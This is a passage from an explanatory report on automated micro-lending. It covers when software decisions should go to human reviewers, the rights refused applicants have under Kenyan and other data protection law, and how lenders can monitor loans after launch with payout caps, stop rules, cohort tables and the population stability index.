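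### Faster data and better questions

Innovations for Poverty Action recommends daily reporting. In the example, the second lender would then see Monday's loan on Tuesday, but lenders would still miss three loans taken in one afternoon. To catch those, they would need to record each loan in a shared register as they approve it. But if each search cost what Gietzen's African bank paid per score, the invented lender would spend more on a search than it earns from a repaid loan of KSh 2,000.

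Slower lending used to give some protection against overlapping loans. Kenyan borrowers took an average of 11 days to secure a loan in 2016, across all loan types, according to FSD Kenya's *Digital Credit in Kenya* (2025), so few people could have collected three loans in three days. A lender could pay part of a loan at once and the rest the next morning, after checking overnight for new debts, provided that other lenders report daily.

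A loan officer who asks the trader about her debts may learn of some that no bureau records, such as money she owes to a savings group or her sister. But the trader may leave some out, particularly if she needs the money badly, and the officer can't know about a loan she will take tomorrow. Software can ask the same question through the phone menu and compare her answer with the bureau's records. It can also look for other lenders' payouts in her payment history, and the lender should make sure its model doesn't count them as income.

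Refusing everyone who has a loan elsewhere would have excluded about one in seven digital borrowers in 2017, including people who could easily afford two small loans. GSMA's *Financial Health Report 2024* (2024) notes that over-indebtedness has no universally accepted definition. A lender can add up everything the applicant must repay in the next month and compare the total with what she has left after her expenses, rather than rely on the number of loans.

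Late data also cause false alarms. With monthly reporting, a loan the trader repaid on the second of the month may look unpaid until the next report, and a lender that counts it will refuse her for money she no longer owes. The officers at Gietzen's African bank can correct such errors, and an automatic lender can too if it lets her submit the payment confirmation and checks it with the other lender before refusing her.

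## Deciding which cases and decisions go to a person

A lender that can't afford to have loan officers review every small loan can still have employees step in where they can find out or change something its software can't. For example, an employee can correct a wrong debt record by checking one payment confirmation, without reading the rest of the application. The table lists five such points, with suggested times for a lender making 30-day loans.

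| Point | What the person must see | Time allowed | What the person may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain application | The doubt to settle, the records behind it and the applicant's answer | 15 minutes' work, within two hours | Approve, reduce or refuse the loan |
| Large limit increase | All repayments due next month, money left after expenses, largest sum repaid so far | One working day | Grant all or part of the increase, or keep the old limit |
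| Appeal against refusal | The reason given, the data behind it and the applicant's correction | Two working days | Reverse the refusal and correct the data |
| Hardship after payout | Balance, fees, coming deductions and other debts | Same day, with collection paused | Due date, instalments, late fees and bureau report |
| Changing or stopping the system | Current approvals and payouts, complaints, recent repayment | Minutes to stop, days to change | Cut-off, limits or model, or whether to lend at all |

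### Approving, refusing and referring

Under the two-threshold rule, a lender uses two cut-off scores instead of one. Software approves everyone above the upper score and refuses everyone below the lower one. Applicants between the two go to a person.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, tested how much it helps to widen the band of cases sent to reviewers. They simulated batches of 10,000 cases and tried 900 pairs of thresholds on each. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is close to 1 only if a system finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. When reviewers saw 20% of the cases, the best F1 score was about 0.93, and each further increase in reviews added less. A narrow band already contains the most doubtful cases, so widening it adds clearer ones that the software would mostly have decided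 correctly.

The researchers also applied the method to their company's system for matching records, where the F1 score passed 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases going to reviewers. They didn't know the correct answers for those records, so they calculated the result by assuming the scores were well calibrated. They also assumed reviewers never make mistakes.

Repayment scores are less clear-cut than the scores in that study, most of which were close to 0 or 1. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the average risk ranged only from 5.5% in the safest fifth to 15.4% in the riskiest. A lender with such a model has few obvious cases, so it can't assume that most of the uncertain ones will fall within a narrow band of scores.

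The band of cases sent to reviewers should also depend on how much each kind of error costs. If both cost the same, reviewers should see the cases closest to 50% risk, as Muric and Minton show. The invented loan of KSh 2,000 earns KSh 160 or loses KSh 1,740, so reviewers should start with the cases closest to its break-even risk of 8.4%. The table shows what a perfect reviewer would add at this and other levels of risk, compared with software that approves below 8.4% and refuses above it.

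| Predicted risk of default | Software alone | Average gain from a perfect review (KSh) | Gain after a review cost of KSh 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Approves | 35 | −65 |
| 5.5% | Approves | 96 | −4 |
| 8.4% | Break-even | 147 | 47 |
| 10% | Refuses | 144 | 44 |
| 15.4% | Refuses | 135 | 35 |
| 40% | Refuses | 96 | −4 |

The gain from review falls quickly as applicants get safer and slowly as they get riskier, so the band should reach further into the refusals than into the approvals. A perfect reviewer would cover her cost at any risk between 5.7% and 37.5%, a range that includes about four-fifths of the applicants in the example. But a reviewer half as good would add at most KSh 73 to any decision, so even the narrowest band would lose money. Experiments comparing officers with models give little reason to expect a short review to be even half as good as a perfect one.

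On a loan of KSh 20,000 with the same terms, the break-even risk is 10.3%, and a perfect review at that risk is worth about KSh 1,760. A reviewer who achieved only a tenth of the possible gain would still cover her cost at any risk between about 6% and 49%. A lender should therefore set the review band separately for each loan size, and its smallest loans may not need one.

### When an officer can settle the doubt

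An officer may be no better than the model at predicting whether an applicant with an uncertain score will repay. If the model is well calibrated, about 92 of every 100 applicants with an 8.4% risk of default will repay. The other eight may default because of something that happens after the decision, such as a child falling ill, which neither the officer nor the applicant can foresee. Other scores are uncertain because the applicant has made few transactions, and an officer who reads the same short record will learn no more from it.

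A loan officer can help when the doubt about an application is a question someone can answer. For example, a credit bureau may list a debt that the applicant has repaid, her deposits may have tripled in a month, or her phone number may have belonged to someone else until recently. In these cases, the lender's software should show the officer what it couldn't resolve.

The lender can check whether referral helps by sending a random half of the applications in the band to reviewers and letting software decide the rest. It should also check whether women, or others with thin records, fall in the band more often and so have to wait for a person.

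### Staffing the band

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a day and refers 5% of them to loan officers. At 15 minutes each, those 500 reviews take 125 hours. If every officer reviews files for eight hours a day, the lender needs about 16 officers.

Sixteen officers is a minimum. An officer who spends six hours a day on reviews can complete 24, so the lender would need 21 officers on duty. If it lends seven days a week and each officer works five, it must employ about 30.

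The workload can also double from one day to the next, if applications rise before Christmas or new customers bunch around the cut-off. If 1,000 files arrive on a day when 16 officers can finish only 512, the officers must either halve the time they spend on each file or leave 488 people waiting until morning. A lender should decide in advance whether to narrow the band on such days or, for example, automatically pay waiting applicants a small part of the loan, limited to what they can clearly afford. If it asked officers to work faster instead, they would find little in their reviews, and the lender would still be paying for them.

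### Raising a borrower's limit

A large limit increase suits human review because the borrower can keep using her old limit while she waits. In the earlier example, the software raised the market trader's limit to KSh 6,750, more than she could repay. A reviewer could compare the new repayment with what she has left each month, ask how she would cover any shortfall, then grant the increase, offer a smaller one or keep the old limit.

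Most loan increases don't need a reviewer, because software can refuse any increase that would take a borrower's total repayments above what she has left after expenses. The lender can reserve reviewers for large loans where the amount left after expenses is in doubt, for example because a trader says she has taken on a second stall that her payment record doesn't show yet.

### What the law gives a refused applicant

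Section 35 of Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (official text, Kenya Law) gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone that significantly affects them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if another law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person consents. Whenever a lender makes such a decision, it must notify the applicant in writing as soon as reasonably practicable. The applicant can then ask the lender to reconsider, or to make a new decision that doesn't rest on software alone. The lender must comply within "a reasonable period" and report the outcome to the applicant in writing.

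The exceptions lift the ban but, as the section is worded, not the duties of notice and reconsideration. The section also isn't limited to refusals, so a borrower whom software approves for a large loan should probably get the same notice. An applicant who wants a person to look at her case should ask for a new decision, because the section doesn't expressly require a person to handle a request to "reconsider". However, Regulation 22 of Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* requires lenders to explain the logic of automated decisions and to ensure that people can obtain human intervention and give their own view.

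The *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July by Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, classes credit scoring as high-risk and requires a human review mechanism. The reviewer must have authority to reverse the decision, and the lender must explain the main scoring factors on request. Lenders must also ensure that credit decisions are "not made solely by automated means without meaningful human involvement". Taken alone, this requirement would rule out fully automatic approval.

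The rest of the guidance suggests a milder rule. Lenders must tell applicants when a decision was automated and let them ask for human review, which would be pointless if no automated decision were lawful. The guidance's example of a digital lender also requires only a right to human review. The exceptions in the Act make this the more natural reading, but a lender with no human reviewers would break the rule under either reading.

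A lender should also be careful about relying on the exception for consent. According to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, consent isn't an appropriate legal basis when people must give it to get a service. A lender that requires every applicant to accept automated scoring may therefore have to argue that the scoring is necessary for the contract. The cost of reviewing a KSh 2,000 loan supports that argument, but the argument is weaker for a loan large enough to cover the cost of a review.

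Kenya also penalizes institutions that refuse credit solely because of a credit reference bureau's score. The penalty is KSh 2 million under regulation 40 of Kenya Law's *The Banking (Credit Reference Bureau) Regulations* (2020). An institution must also give a refused customer its reasons immediately and in writing. The Central Bank of Kenya has ordered bureaus to print a reminder of the rule about scores at the top of every credit report, according to its *Update on the Credit Information Sharing Framework*.

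This rule doesn't require a person to decide, so software can comply by combining the bureau score with payment records. The rule doesn't mention the lender's own repayment score. It covers banks, microfinance banks and savings cooperatives, but its definition of "institution" doesn't name digital credit providers. A trader refused by a bank is therefore entitled to written reasons at once, but one refused by an app lender may have to ask for them under data protection law.

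Like Kenya's data protection rules, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, with similar exceptions for contract, law and explicit consent. If a lender relies on contract or consent, the applicant can obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Section 37 of Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 is similar.

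In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to SCHUFA, a German credit bureau whose score had led a bank to refuse a woman a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 may therefore still apply when an employee merely signs off on an outside firm's score. The judgment doesn't bind Kenyan or Nigerian courts, though it may influence how they read similar wording in their own laws.

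| Rule | Human review before payout? | Human review on request? |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Data Protection Act and regulations | No, if an exception applies | Yes |
| Kenya, guidance of July 2026 | One sentence suggests it | Yes |
| Kenya, rule on bureau scores | No | No |
| Nigeria, Data Protection Act, section 37 | No, if an exception applies | Yes |
| EU, Article 22 | No, if an exception applies | Yes, though a law that authorises the decision may set other safeguards |

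### An appeal from a basic phone

A legal right to review is of little use to a trader who can't read the refusal, doesn't know whom to call or has to wait until the stock she wanted to buy is gone. Suppose a lender refuses her because a bureau lists a KSh 3,000 loan as 40 days overdue, although she has repaid it. The lender should text her the refusal in the language she chose in the phone menu, name the other lender and the debt, and tell her that software made the decision. She should be able to dispute it for free by replying with one digit.

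A reviewer then phones the applicant. She reads out the code from her mobile-money payment confirmation, and he checks it against the payment record or with the other lender. He needs access to everything the software used and the authority to approve the loan himself. In an example about a refused insurance claim, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner requires a qualified reviewer to examine the case afresh, so a call centre employee who can only read the refusal back to her doesn't meet that standard.

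The lender shouldn't wait for the bureau to correct its file. Under the credit bureau regulations, a bureau has five working days to pass on a dispute, the firm that supplied the data has 21 days to investigate, and the bureau has another five working days to notify lenders of a change. That adds up to about five weeks, which is longer than the loan. If the investigation isn't finished after 21 days, the disputed entry must be removed from the file. A customer has to raise the dispute in writing, so the reviewer should offer to send the dispute for her.

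The Central Bank of Kenya (2022) complained in a circular that borrowers had been listed incorrectly and that institutions had failed to deal promptly with complaints. Digital lenders must resolve complaints within 30 days and record the outcomes, according to Vellum's *New regulations set to tame predatory digital lending practices in Kenya*. Kenya Law's *The Central Bank of Kenya (Digital Credit Providers) Regulations* (2022), which cover these lenders, don't apply to banks. The central bank has since drafted new regulations, covered in its *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026), so a lender should check which version is in force.

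Thirty days is too long for a trader who needs stock this week, so the lender should aim for two working days. If the reviewer upholds the refusal, he should explain why and tell the trader that she can complain to the Data Commissioner. The Act allows her to complain orally, and the Commissioner must finish investigating within 90 days.

Some refusals are based on correct data. If the trader has simply made too few transactions, the reviewer can tell her so and offer a very small first loan, but he shouldn't invent a reason that sounds more precise.

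### Measuring whether appeals work

Suppose the lender with 10,000 daily applications refuses the riskiest fifth, and 5% of the 2,000 people it refuses appeal. At 15 minutes each, the 100 appeals take 25 hours, a day's work for just over three officers. If the reviewers reverse 30 refusals, the reversal rate is 30%.

A low reversal rate may mean that the refusals were sound or that reviewers uphold whatever the software decided, while a high rate may reflect careful reviewers or bad data. The lender should record the cause of each reversal, because 20 reversals in a week over the same wrong bureau file point to an error that probably affects many people who never appealed. The lender can also submit test appeals containing a known mistake and count how many the reviewers correct.

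The lender should then track repayment on loans that the software refused and a reviewer approved. It should compare these borrowers with people in the random approval sample who had similar scores, because borrowers whom the software approved were safer to begin with. If 15% of the random sample default within 30 days of the due date and only 8% of the reviewer-approved borrowers do, the reviewers are probably finding good borrowers. The lender needs several hundred loans in each group before it can trust a gap of that size. If a reviewer corrected wrong data, the lender should recalculate the score and compare the borrower with others at the new score.

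Other useful measures are the share of refused applicants who appeal and how long they wait, both broken down by gender, language and type of phone (basic or smartphone). The lender should also phone some of those who didn't appeal and ask whether they understood why they were refused and knew they could appeal.

Even a good appeals process corrects only a small share of wrongful refusals. In the example, nearly 1,700 of the 2,000 people refused each day would have repaid, and the reviewers help at most 30 of them. Most of the others have accurate records, but the model can't tell them apart from defaulters. A better model or a lower cut-off would help them more than appeals would.

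### Hardship after payout

A borrower who has lost her income needs someone who can change the terms before the lender takes her next deposit. The lender should let her report a problem through the phone menu, and should pause deductions, late fees and bureau reports until it answers her. The reviewer needs to see what she owes, what the lender is about to deduct and which other debts she has. He should be able to move the due date, waive fees and agree instalments.

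Software can handle ordinary cases. If the trader owes KSh 3,270 and can't pay it all at once, the menu can offer four weekly instalments of about KSh 818, the kind of plan that brought in more payments in the Zambian trial. A person is more useful when the borrower can't manage the standard plan, disputes the debt or has had a death in the family. If each review costs KSh 100, the lender breaks even when reviews increase the amount collected by an average of KSh 100 per case.

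Kenya has also tried relief without individual review. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Credit Repair Framework* had banks take at least 50% off non-performing mobile loans that they had reported to a credit bureau and that were outstanding at the end of October 2022. The scheme was due to end in May 2023. A general discount can reach many people quickly, but it gives the same help to someone who could have paid as to someone who couldn't. Kenya's discount also came after banks had reported the borrowers, whereas a hardship review can prevent a bad report.

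### Who can change or stop the system

The most consequential human decisions affect everyone who applies. If the lender approves 8,000 loans a day at KSh 2,000 each, it pays out KSh 16 million a day. A broken data feed that gives everyone a good score from 6 p.m. on Friday to 6 a.m. on Monday could affect KSh 40 million of lending, even if reviewers handle the cases they see carefully.

At every hour, someone on duty must be able to stop payouts within minutes, without first proving what has gone wrong. That person needs to see the number and size of approvals compared with a normal day, the results of identity checks, and any recent change to the model or its data. They should also be able to lower limits or return to the previous model. Restarting payouts, raising limits or loosening the approval cut-off can wait until a second person, who isn't responsible for meeting lending targets,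 approves it.

The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner requires a documented procedure for retraining a model, making major changes to its training data, using it for a new purpose or switching to another outside AI provider. The lender must reassess the privacy risks before making any of these changes, and a committee or similar body must oversee the system. The lender's procedure should also cover changes to the cut-off and to the rule that sets loan limits from scores, because changing either can put thousands of people into debt even if the model stays the same.

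If a phone company or scoring firm runs part of the process, the lender's manager may not be able to stop payouts directly. The contract should require the partner to stop them at any hour if the lender asks, and the two companies should rehearse this before launch. They also need to agree on what happens to people whose loans are approved but not yet paid out, and what to tell them.

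## Monitoring loans after launch

A lender that makes 30-day loans has to wait at least a month to find out whether a fault in its scoring has affected repayment. If it makes 50,000 loans a day of KSh 2,000 each, it will have paid out 1.5 million loans worth KSh 3 billion by the time the first loans affected by the fault fall due. Many people pay a few days late, so the lender might count a loan as defaulted only once it is 7 days overdue. By then, the total will have reached 1.85 million loans worth KSh 3.7 billion.

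If the fault raises the default rate from 10% to 20%, an extra 185,000 of these loans will default. A default on the invented loan leaves the lender KSh 1,900 worse off than a repayment, so the extra defaults would cost the lender about KSh 352 million.

### Starting small

The damage depends on how bad the fault is, how long it stays hidden and how many loans the lender makes each day. The lender can't choose how bad the fault is, but it can limit the other two. Suppose it can afford to lose KSh 5 million to a hidden fault in a new product, and it thinks a bad fault could raise default by 20 percentage points. If it needs 37 days to notice, the most loans it can safely make each day is

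5,000,000 / (37 × 0.20 × 1,900) ≈ 355.

The lender can get an earlier signal by giving some of the loans a 7-day term. It would then notice the fault after 14 days and could make 940 loans a day at the same risk. A hundred short loans would be enough, because about 10 would normally default and a fault this bad would raise the number to about 30, which is far too many to be chance. A smaller fault would take longer to detect but would do less damage each day.

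Some borrowers who could repay within a month can't repay within a week, so the lender should offer 7-day loans only to people who can afford them, and charge less for these loans. It should compare their default rate with that of earlier 7-day loans. The lender also can't use short loans to detect problems that appear in the fourth week, such as a borrower's rent and loan falling due together.

Once the first loans have performed as expected, the lender can make more. Quadrupling the number of daily loans three times would take it from 940 to about 60,000. If the lender waits 37 days for the 30-day results before each increase, this would take less than four months.

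At least one large firm, Optasia, describes launching this way. It scores borrowers for phone companies and banks in 38 countries and covers losses when borrowers default. In its *FY25 Results Call Transcript* (2026), chief financial officer Mariusz Dabrowski says each new project has a "ramp-up or 'babysitting' period" and grows only when the company is comfortable with the level of default. He doesn't say what default rate the company accepts or how many loans it needs to see first.

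A lender should introduce a new model in the same way, and keep using the old model for a random 5% of applicants. If defaults rise under both models, the cause is probably the economy or a payment fault. If they rise only under the new model, the lender can switch back.

### Payout caps and stop rules

A payout cap limits the damage from an unnoticed fault. A lender that expects to pay out KSh 100 million a day might have its software stop at KSh 120 million. If payouts were spread evenly over the day and a fault paid every loan twice, payouts would reach the cap after about 14 hours, with KSh 60 million already paid in error. An hourly cap of KSh 5 million would stop payouts after about 36 minutes. In practice, the lender should base each hour's cap on payouts in the same hour of normal weeks.

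A cap doesn't help if a fault leaves total lending unchanged but gives the loans to the wrong people. For that, the lender needs a rule that halts approvals when repayment gets worse, and the rule has to allow for chance. If the true default rate is 10%, the rate among 1,000 loans has a standard error of

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points.

A rate of 11% is about one standard error above normal, and chance produces a rate at least that high in roughly one batch in seven. A rate of 13% is more than three standard errors above normal, which should happen by chance about once in 1,000 batches. The lender would need about 9,000 loans to detect a rise to 11% as clearly.

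This calculation assumes that borrowers default independently. But a flood or a closed market can stop many people from repaying in the same week, so the default rate varies more than the formula predicts. The lender should check how much its rates varied in past weeks when nothing was wrong, and set wider thresholds if necessary.

The lender can then write down a rule such as this one:

- If at least 12% of the latest 1,000 seven-day loans default, halve the number of loans to new borrowers.
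- If at least 13% default, stop lending to new borrowers and stop raising limits until someone finds the cause.

The lender should set these numbers before launch, because a manager with a growth target can otherwise find a reason to discount a bad week.

Halting all lending could cause defaults. If people repay partly to get the next loan, as Carlson suggests, some may stop paying when they hear there won't be one. The lender can reduce this risk by continuing to lend to repeat borrowers at their existing limits, unless the fault affects them too.

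A regulator can also force a lender to stop making loans. In 2026, Optasia's airtime loans in Nigeria stopped for two months after a conflict with new lending laws, according to Business Day's *Optasia surges on forecast of up to 60% revenue growth* (2026). A lender should therefore plan how to keep collecting repayments and answering borrowers if it can't make new loans.

### Following each cohort

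The lender should group loans into cohorts by payout week and compare the cohorts at the same age. In the example below, each cohort has 10,000 loans, of which 20% run for 7 days, 30% for 14 days and 50% for 30 days. The lender counts a loan as defaulted when it is 7 days overdue, so defaults appear 14, 21 and 37 days after payout. The table shows the share of each cohort that had defaulted by each of those days, using data available at the end of week 8.

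| Paid out in | By day 14 | By day 21 | By day 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| Week 2 | 2.1% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| Week 3 | 2.0% | 5.0% | Not yet known |
| Week 4 | 2.1% | 5.0% | Not yet known |
| Week 5 | 2.9% | 6.9% | Not yet known |
| Week 6 | 3.0% | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Repayment got worse in week 5. The lender could have seen the first sign at the end of week 7, more than three weeks before the 30-day loans from week 5 could count as defaulted. A defaulted loan stays in these figures even if the borrower pays later, so the lender should record late repayments separately.

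The comparison works only if the cohorts contain similar loans. If the lender had made more 7-day loans in week 5, the day-14 figure would have risen even if everyone repaid as before. More first-time borrowers would also raise it. The lender should therefore keep separate tables for each loan length, and for new and repeat borrowers.

The share of the current loan balance that is overdue can't replace a cohort table, because it falls when a lender grows quickly. OPay, a payments company that also lends in Nigeria, had 34.2% of its loan balance overdue in December 2025 and 27.4% in June 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OPay earns more from lending than payments as profit hits $90.9 million* (2026). The overdue amount rose from $93.7 million to $113.8 million over those six months, but the share fell because the total balance grew faster. OPay also removed $113.2 million of bad loans from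 the balance during that period by writing them off. These figures don't show whether new borrowers repaid better or worse than earlier ones.

A lender can also track, as a group, everyone whose limit it raised in the same week. Dabrowski argues that larger loans may have lower default rates because they usually go to people taking their third, fifth or sixth loan. That pattern would reflect whom Optasia chooses for larger loans, so to measure the effect of the increase, a lender should compare the group with equally good borrowers whose increases it delayed at random.

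### The population stability index

Lenders don't have to wait for repayments to notice that their applicants have changed. The usual measure is the population stability index, which compares how applicants are spread across score bands now with how they were spread when the lender built the model. For each band, the lender calculates

(actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

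and adds up the results. In this example, the bands each held 20% of applicants when the lender built the model.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 20% | 15% | 0.0144 |
| Second | 20% | 18% | 0.0021 |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 22% | 0.0019 |
| Riskiest | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0296 |

The index is 0.03. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a value above 0.25 means a substantial change. If the bands have the default rates from the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, this shift would raise the average risk from 10% to about 10.6%.

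The rule of thumb does not adjust for the number of applicants, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. With five bands and 100 applicants, chance alone will push the index above about 0.095 one time in 20. With 50,000 applicants, that figure falls to about 0.0002. An index of 0.03 could easily be due to chance with 100 applicants, but is clear evidence of a change with 50,000.

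A statistically significant change can still be too small to matter. In one example by du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard statistical test easily detects this change, but no lender would rebuild its model because of it.

If a very small band's share rises from 0.1% to 3%, that change alone adds almost 0.1 to the index. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns of false alarms from this effect and proposes treating the index as a statistical test, with a known chance of error. If a band was empty when the lender built the model, the index becomes infinite as soon as one applicant falls into it. The lender can avoid both problems by merging small bands.

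A simpler measure, which du Pisanie and colleagues recommend for its clarity, is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each band. Managers can understand it without knowing about logarithms. For the table, the sum is 93%, so at least 7% of applicants would have to change bands to restore the original pattern.

### What the index can't detect

The index measures only who applies, so defaults can rise without changing it. Suppose food prices rise and the default rate doubles in every band, taking overall default from 10% to 20%. If each band still holds 20% of applicants, the index stays at zero.

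Inflation could make applicants look safer. If a trader's prices rise, more money passes through her account, and the model may give her a better score even though she has less left after buying food.

Changes in the data can also cancel each other out. If rising deposits improve scores while an influx of new customers with short records lowers them, the average score may barely move. The lender should therefore calculate the index for important features as well as for the score, but not for every feature. The model described in Optasia (2025), the company's announcement of its stock market listing, generates more than 100,000 features per customer. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, checking them all would produce about 100 false alarms each time.

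The lender needs to check calibration in each band to see whether default has risen within it. If default is twice the prediction in every band, the lender can correct its risk estimates or tighten its cut-off. Without correcting its estimates, a lender that counts profit from later loans and accepts risks of up to 24.3% would have to lower its cut-off to a predicted risk of about 12%. If default has risen in only one band, a feature that matters mainly for those applicants may no longer predict default.

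Optasia's managers were fairly relaxed about inflation in early 2026, when conflict in the Middle East had raised fuel prices. On the March results call, the chief executive, Salvador Anglada, said that the business depended less on the wider economy than on local conditions. In Financial Mail's *Optasia* (2026), he acknowledged that a longer conflict and faster inflation would strain household finances, but said the company could adjust its lending quickly. Short loans make quick changes possible, but the lender still has to notice the problem, and the car-loan software studied during the pandemic kept lending much as before.

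### Faults outside the model

A rise in apparent default may come from missing repayment records rather than from who got the loans. Suppose the phone company fails to pass on 1% of repayments. If borrowers repay 45,000 loans a day, 450 people who have paid will look overdue each day. The lender might automatically charge them late fees and report them to the credit bureau. Default would also seem to rise by almost one percentage point, and the lender might respond by refusing good applicants. It can prevent this by matching every payment in the phone company's records with a loan in its own records daily.

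The same daily match can reveal duplicate payouts, which can happen when the phone company is slow to confirm a payment and the lender's software sends the instruction again. To prevent them, the lender should give each loan a unique number that the phone company will pay only once. A trader who receives KSh 4,000 instead of KSh 2,000 may have spent it on stock before the lender notices. Taking the extra KSh 2,000 from her next deposit without warning could leave her unable to pay her rent, so the lender should contact her first and agree on a repayment date.

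During an outage, a borrower may be unable to repay on the due date even though she has the money. The lender should move the due date for everyone affected and cancel any late fees, without waiting for complaints. An outage can also cause wrong approvals. If the credit bureau's system is down and the lender's software treats the missing reply as "no other loans", it will approve people who are deep in debt. The software should pause limit increases and refuse new borrowers until the connection returns.

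Data can also change without any outage. If a phone company starts sending balances in cents instead of shillings, every customer will look 100 times richer, and the population stability index will jump the same day. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a new lender checks everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign. A model that treats frequent credit checks as a sign of risk will then give people worse scores, although nothing about them has changed. The index can't distinguish this from a real change in applicants, so someone has to investigate the cause.

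Wrong deductions need the fastest response, because a lender with access to the borrower's account can take her money before she knows about the mistake. The software might collect the same instalment twice, or keep deducting after she has cleared her debt. Before every deduction, it should check that the deduction will not bring the total taken above what she owes. If it takes too much, the lender should refund her the same day.

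### Signs of harm in loans that borrowers repay

Some borrowers get into trouble without defaulting. Suppose a trader borrows KSh 2,000, repays KSh 2,200 a month later and immediately borrows KSh 2,000 again. If she keeps doing this, after five months her record shows five loans repaid on time, but she has paid KSh 1,000 in fees and still owes KSh 2,200.

Quick reborrowing isn't always a bad sign, because a trader may need new stock every month and earn more from it than the loan fee. The lender should look more closely if a borrower's account is almost empty after each repayment and her loans aren't getting smaller. Carboni advises lenders to avoid product features that encourage endless rollovers, and automatically offering a new loan right after repayment may be such a feature.

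Late fees can also rise while the default rate stays the same. Suppose 10% of borrowers still fail to pay within 30 days of the due date, but the share who pay a late fee of KSh 250 rises from 20% to 35%. A lender making 50,000 loans a day then collects almost KSh 1.9 million more in fees on each day's loans. Because this increases profit, the people responsible for profit shouldn't be the only ones who see the share of borrowers paying late fees.

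The lender should count complaints per 10,000 loans and sort them by cause, such as missing payments, wrong deductions or loans the customer never requested. A sudden rise in one category may reveal a fault before any other check does. A fall is harder to interpret, because customers may have stopped complaining because they got no reply. The lender should also record how long complaints take to resolve and how much money it refunds.

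### What lenders disclose

Lenders and scoring firms publish little about how they monitor loans. Optasia says in its listing announcement that it has "24/7 service performance monitoring" and continuously reassesses customers' risk. A job advertisement from the scoring firm Jumo, *Technical Portfolio Analyst*, describes a team responsible for "daily loan book operations" within a set risk appetite. Both are the companies' own descriptions, and neither gives a threshold for stopping. Carboni cites the number of people using Safaricom's Fuliza, but that number doesn't show how closely anyone monitors the loans.

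Companies are more willing to publish repayment rates. Tala's general manager in Kenya said in a May 2024 interview that borrowers repaid 95% of its loans, according to The Standard's *How AI is helping mobile loan apps avoid defaulters*. Raptor Group, one of JUMO's investors, gives a repayment rate of 96% on its web page *JUMO* and also reports default below 4% in French-speaking Africa. ITWeb's *Optasia H1 revenue rises 58% to $185.3m* has the latest figures for Optasia.

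| Company | Self-reported figure | What a reader would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Tala, Kenya | 95% of loans repaid | Days overdue, and how many people paid late |
| Jumo, eight markets | 96% repayment over more than 300 million loans | Days overdue, and the rate on recent loans |
| Jumo, French-speaking Africa | Default below 4% over more than four million loans | Days overdue, and the rate for new borrowers |
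| Optasia, 38 countries | Default of 1.3% in the first half of 2026, up from 1.1% a year earlier | Days overdue, and separate rates for airtime and cash loans |

An average over a company's whole history can hide a recent problem. If borrowers had repaid 96% of Jumo's first 290 million loans but only 80% of the next 10 million, the overall repayment rate would still be about 95.5%.

Carboni, citing a report on Nigerian lenders, writes that lenders commonly plan for a default rate of 30–40%, but also doesn't say how many days late a loan must be to count as a default. That rate is about ten times the rates in the table. The gap may come partly from real differences between lenders and partly from how they count defaults.

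Optasia's low default rate seems to be a share of the money lent over the year, not of the number of loans or borrowers. Its *2025 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) show a charge of $65.2 million in 2025 for expected losses on the loans it guarantees. That is 1.2% of the $5.5 billion it helped lend that year, which matches its published default rate for 2025. The same calculation for 2024 gives 0.9%, which also matches the published rate.

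At the end of 2025, Optasia faced possible losses of $317.9 million on borrowers' debts, according to Launch Base Africa (2026). The accounts show that it had set aside $33.2 million for those losses, or about 10%. This is much higher than the earlier percentage, but both can be correct because Optasia's partners lend the same money many times a year, while unpaid loans stay on the books. Ernst & Young audited the accounts and tested the assumptions behind these provisions, so the accounts are better evidence than a repayment rate from an interview.

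Optasia's rate is also a poor guide to default on a KSh 2,000 loan. The company handles about 34 million loan transactions a day worth about $15 million, an average of 44 cents each, and many are airtime advances. Of the $5.5 billion, $2.3 billion went to small cash loans. Even if all the losses came from these loans, they would be only 2.8% of that amount. But Optasia's figures probably include no Kenyan loans. The company had hoped to launch in Kenya with M-Pesa around mid-2026 and was still working to enter the market in September, according to Business Day's *Optasia expands growth as MFS gains momentum* (2026).

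### A schedule of checks

The table below suggests a schedule for the lender with 50,000 loans a day. The thresholds are starting points. The lender should adjust them on a fixed date each quarter, based on how often they raise false alarms, and never while an alarm is active. Each owner needs a deputy and the authority to take the listed action without asking the sales team.

| When | Check | Owner | Threshold | Action |
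|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Payouts by hour and in total | Duty manager | 20% above plan | Software stops payouts |
| Daily | Payouts and repayments matched with the phone company's records | Head of finance | Any duplicate payout, or 0.1% of repayments unmatched after a day | Stop the duplicates; pause late fees and bureau reports |
| Daily | Missing or changed data | Head of data | 1% of values missing, or a main feature's average moves by 20% | Stop loans to new borrowers and limit increases |
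| Daily | Deductions above the amount owed | Head of customer care | Any case | Stop deductions and refund the borrower |
| Weekly | Latest 1,000 seven-day loans, counted as defaulted at 7 days overdue | Head of credit risk | 12%; 13% | Halve loans to new borrowers; stop them |
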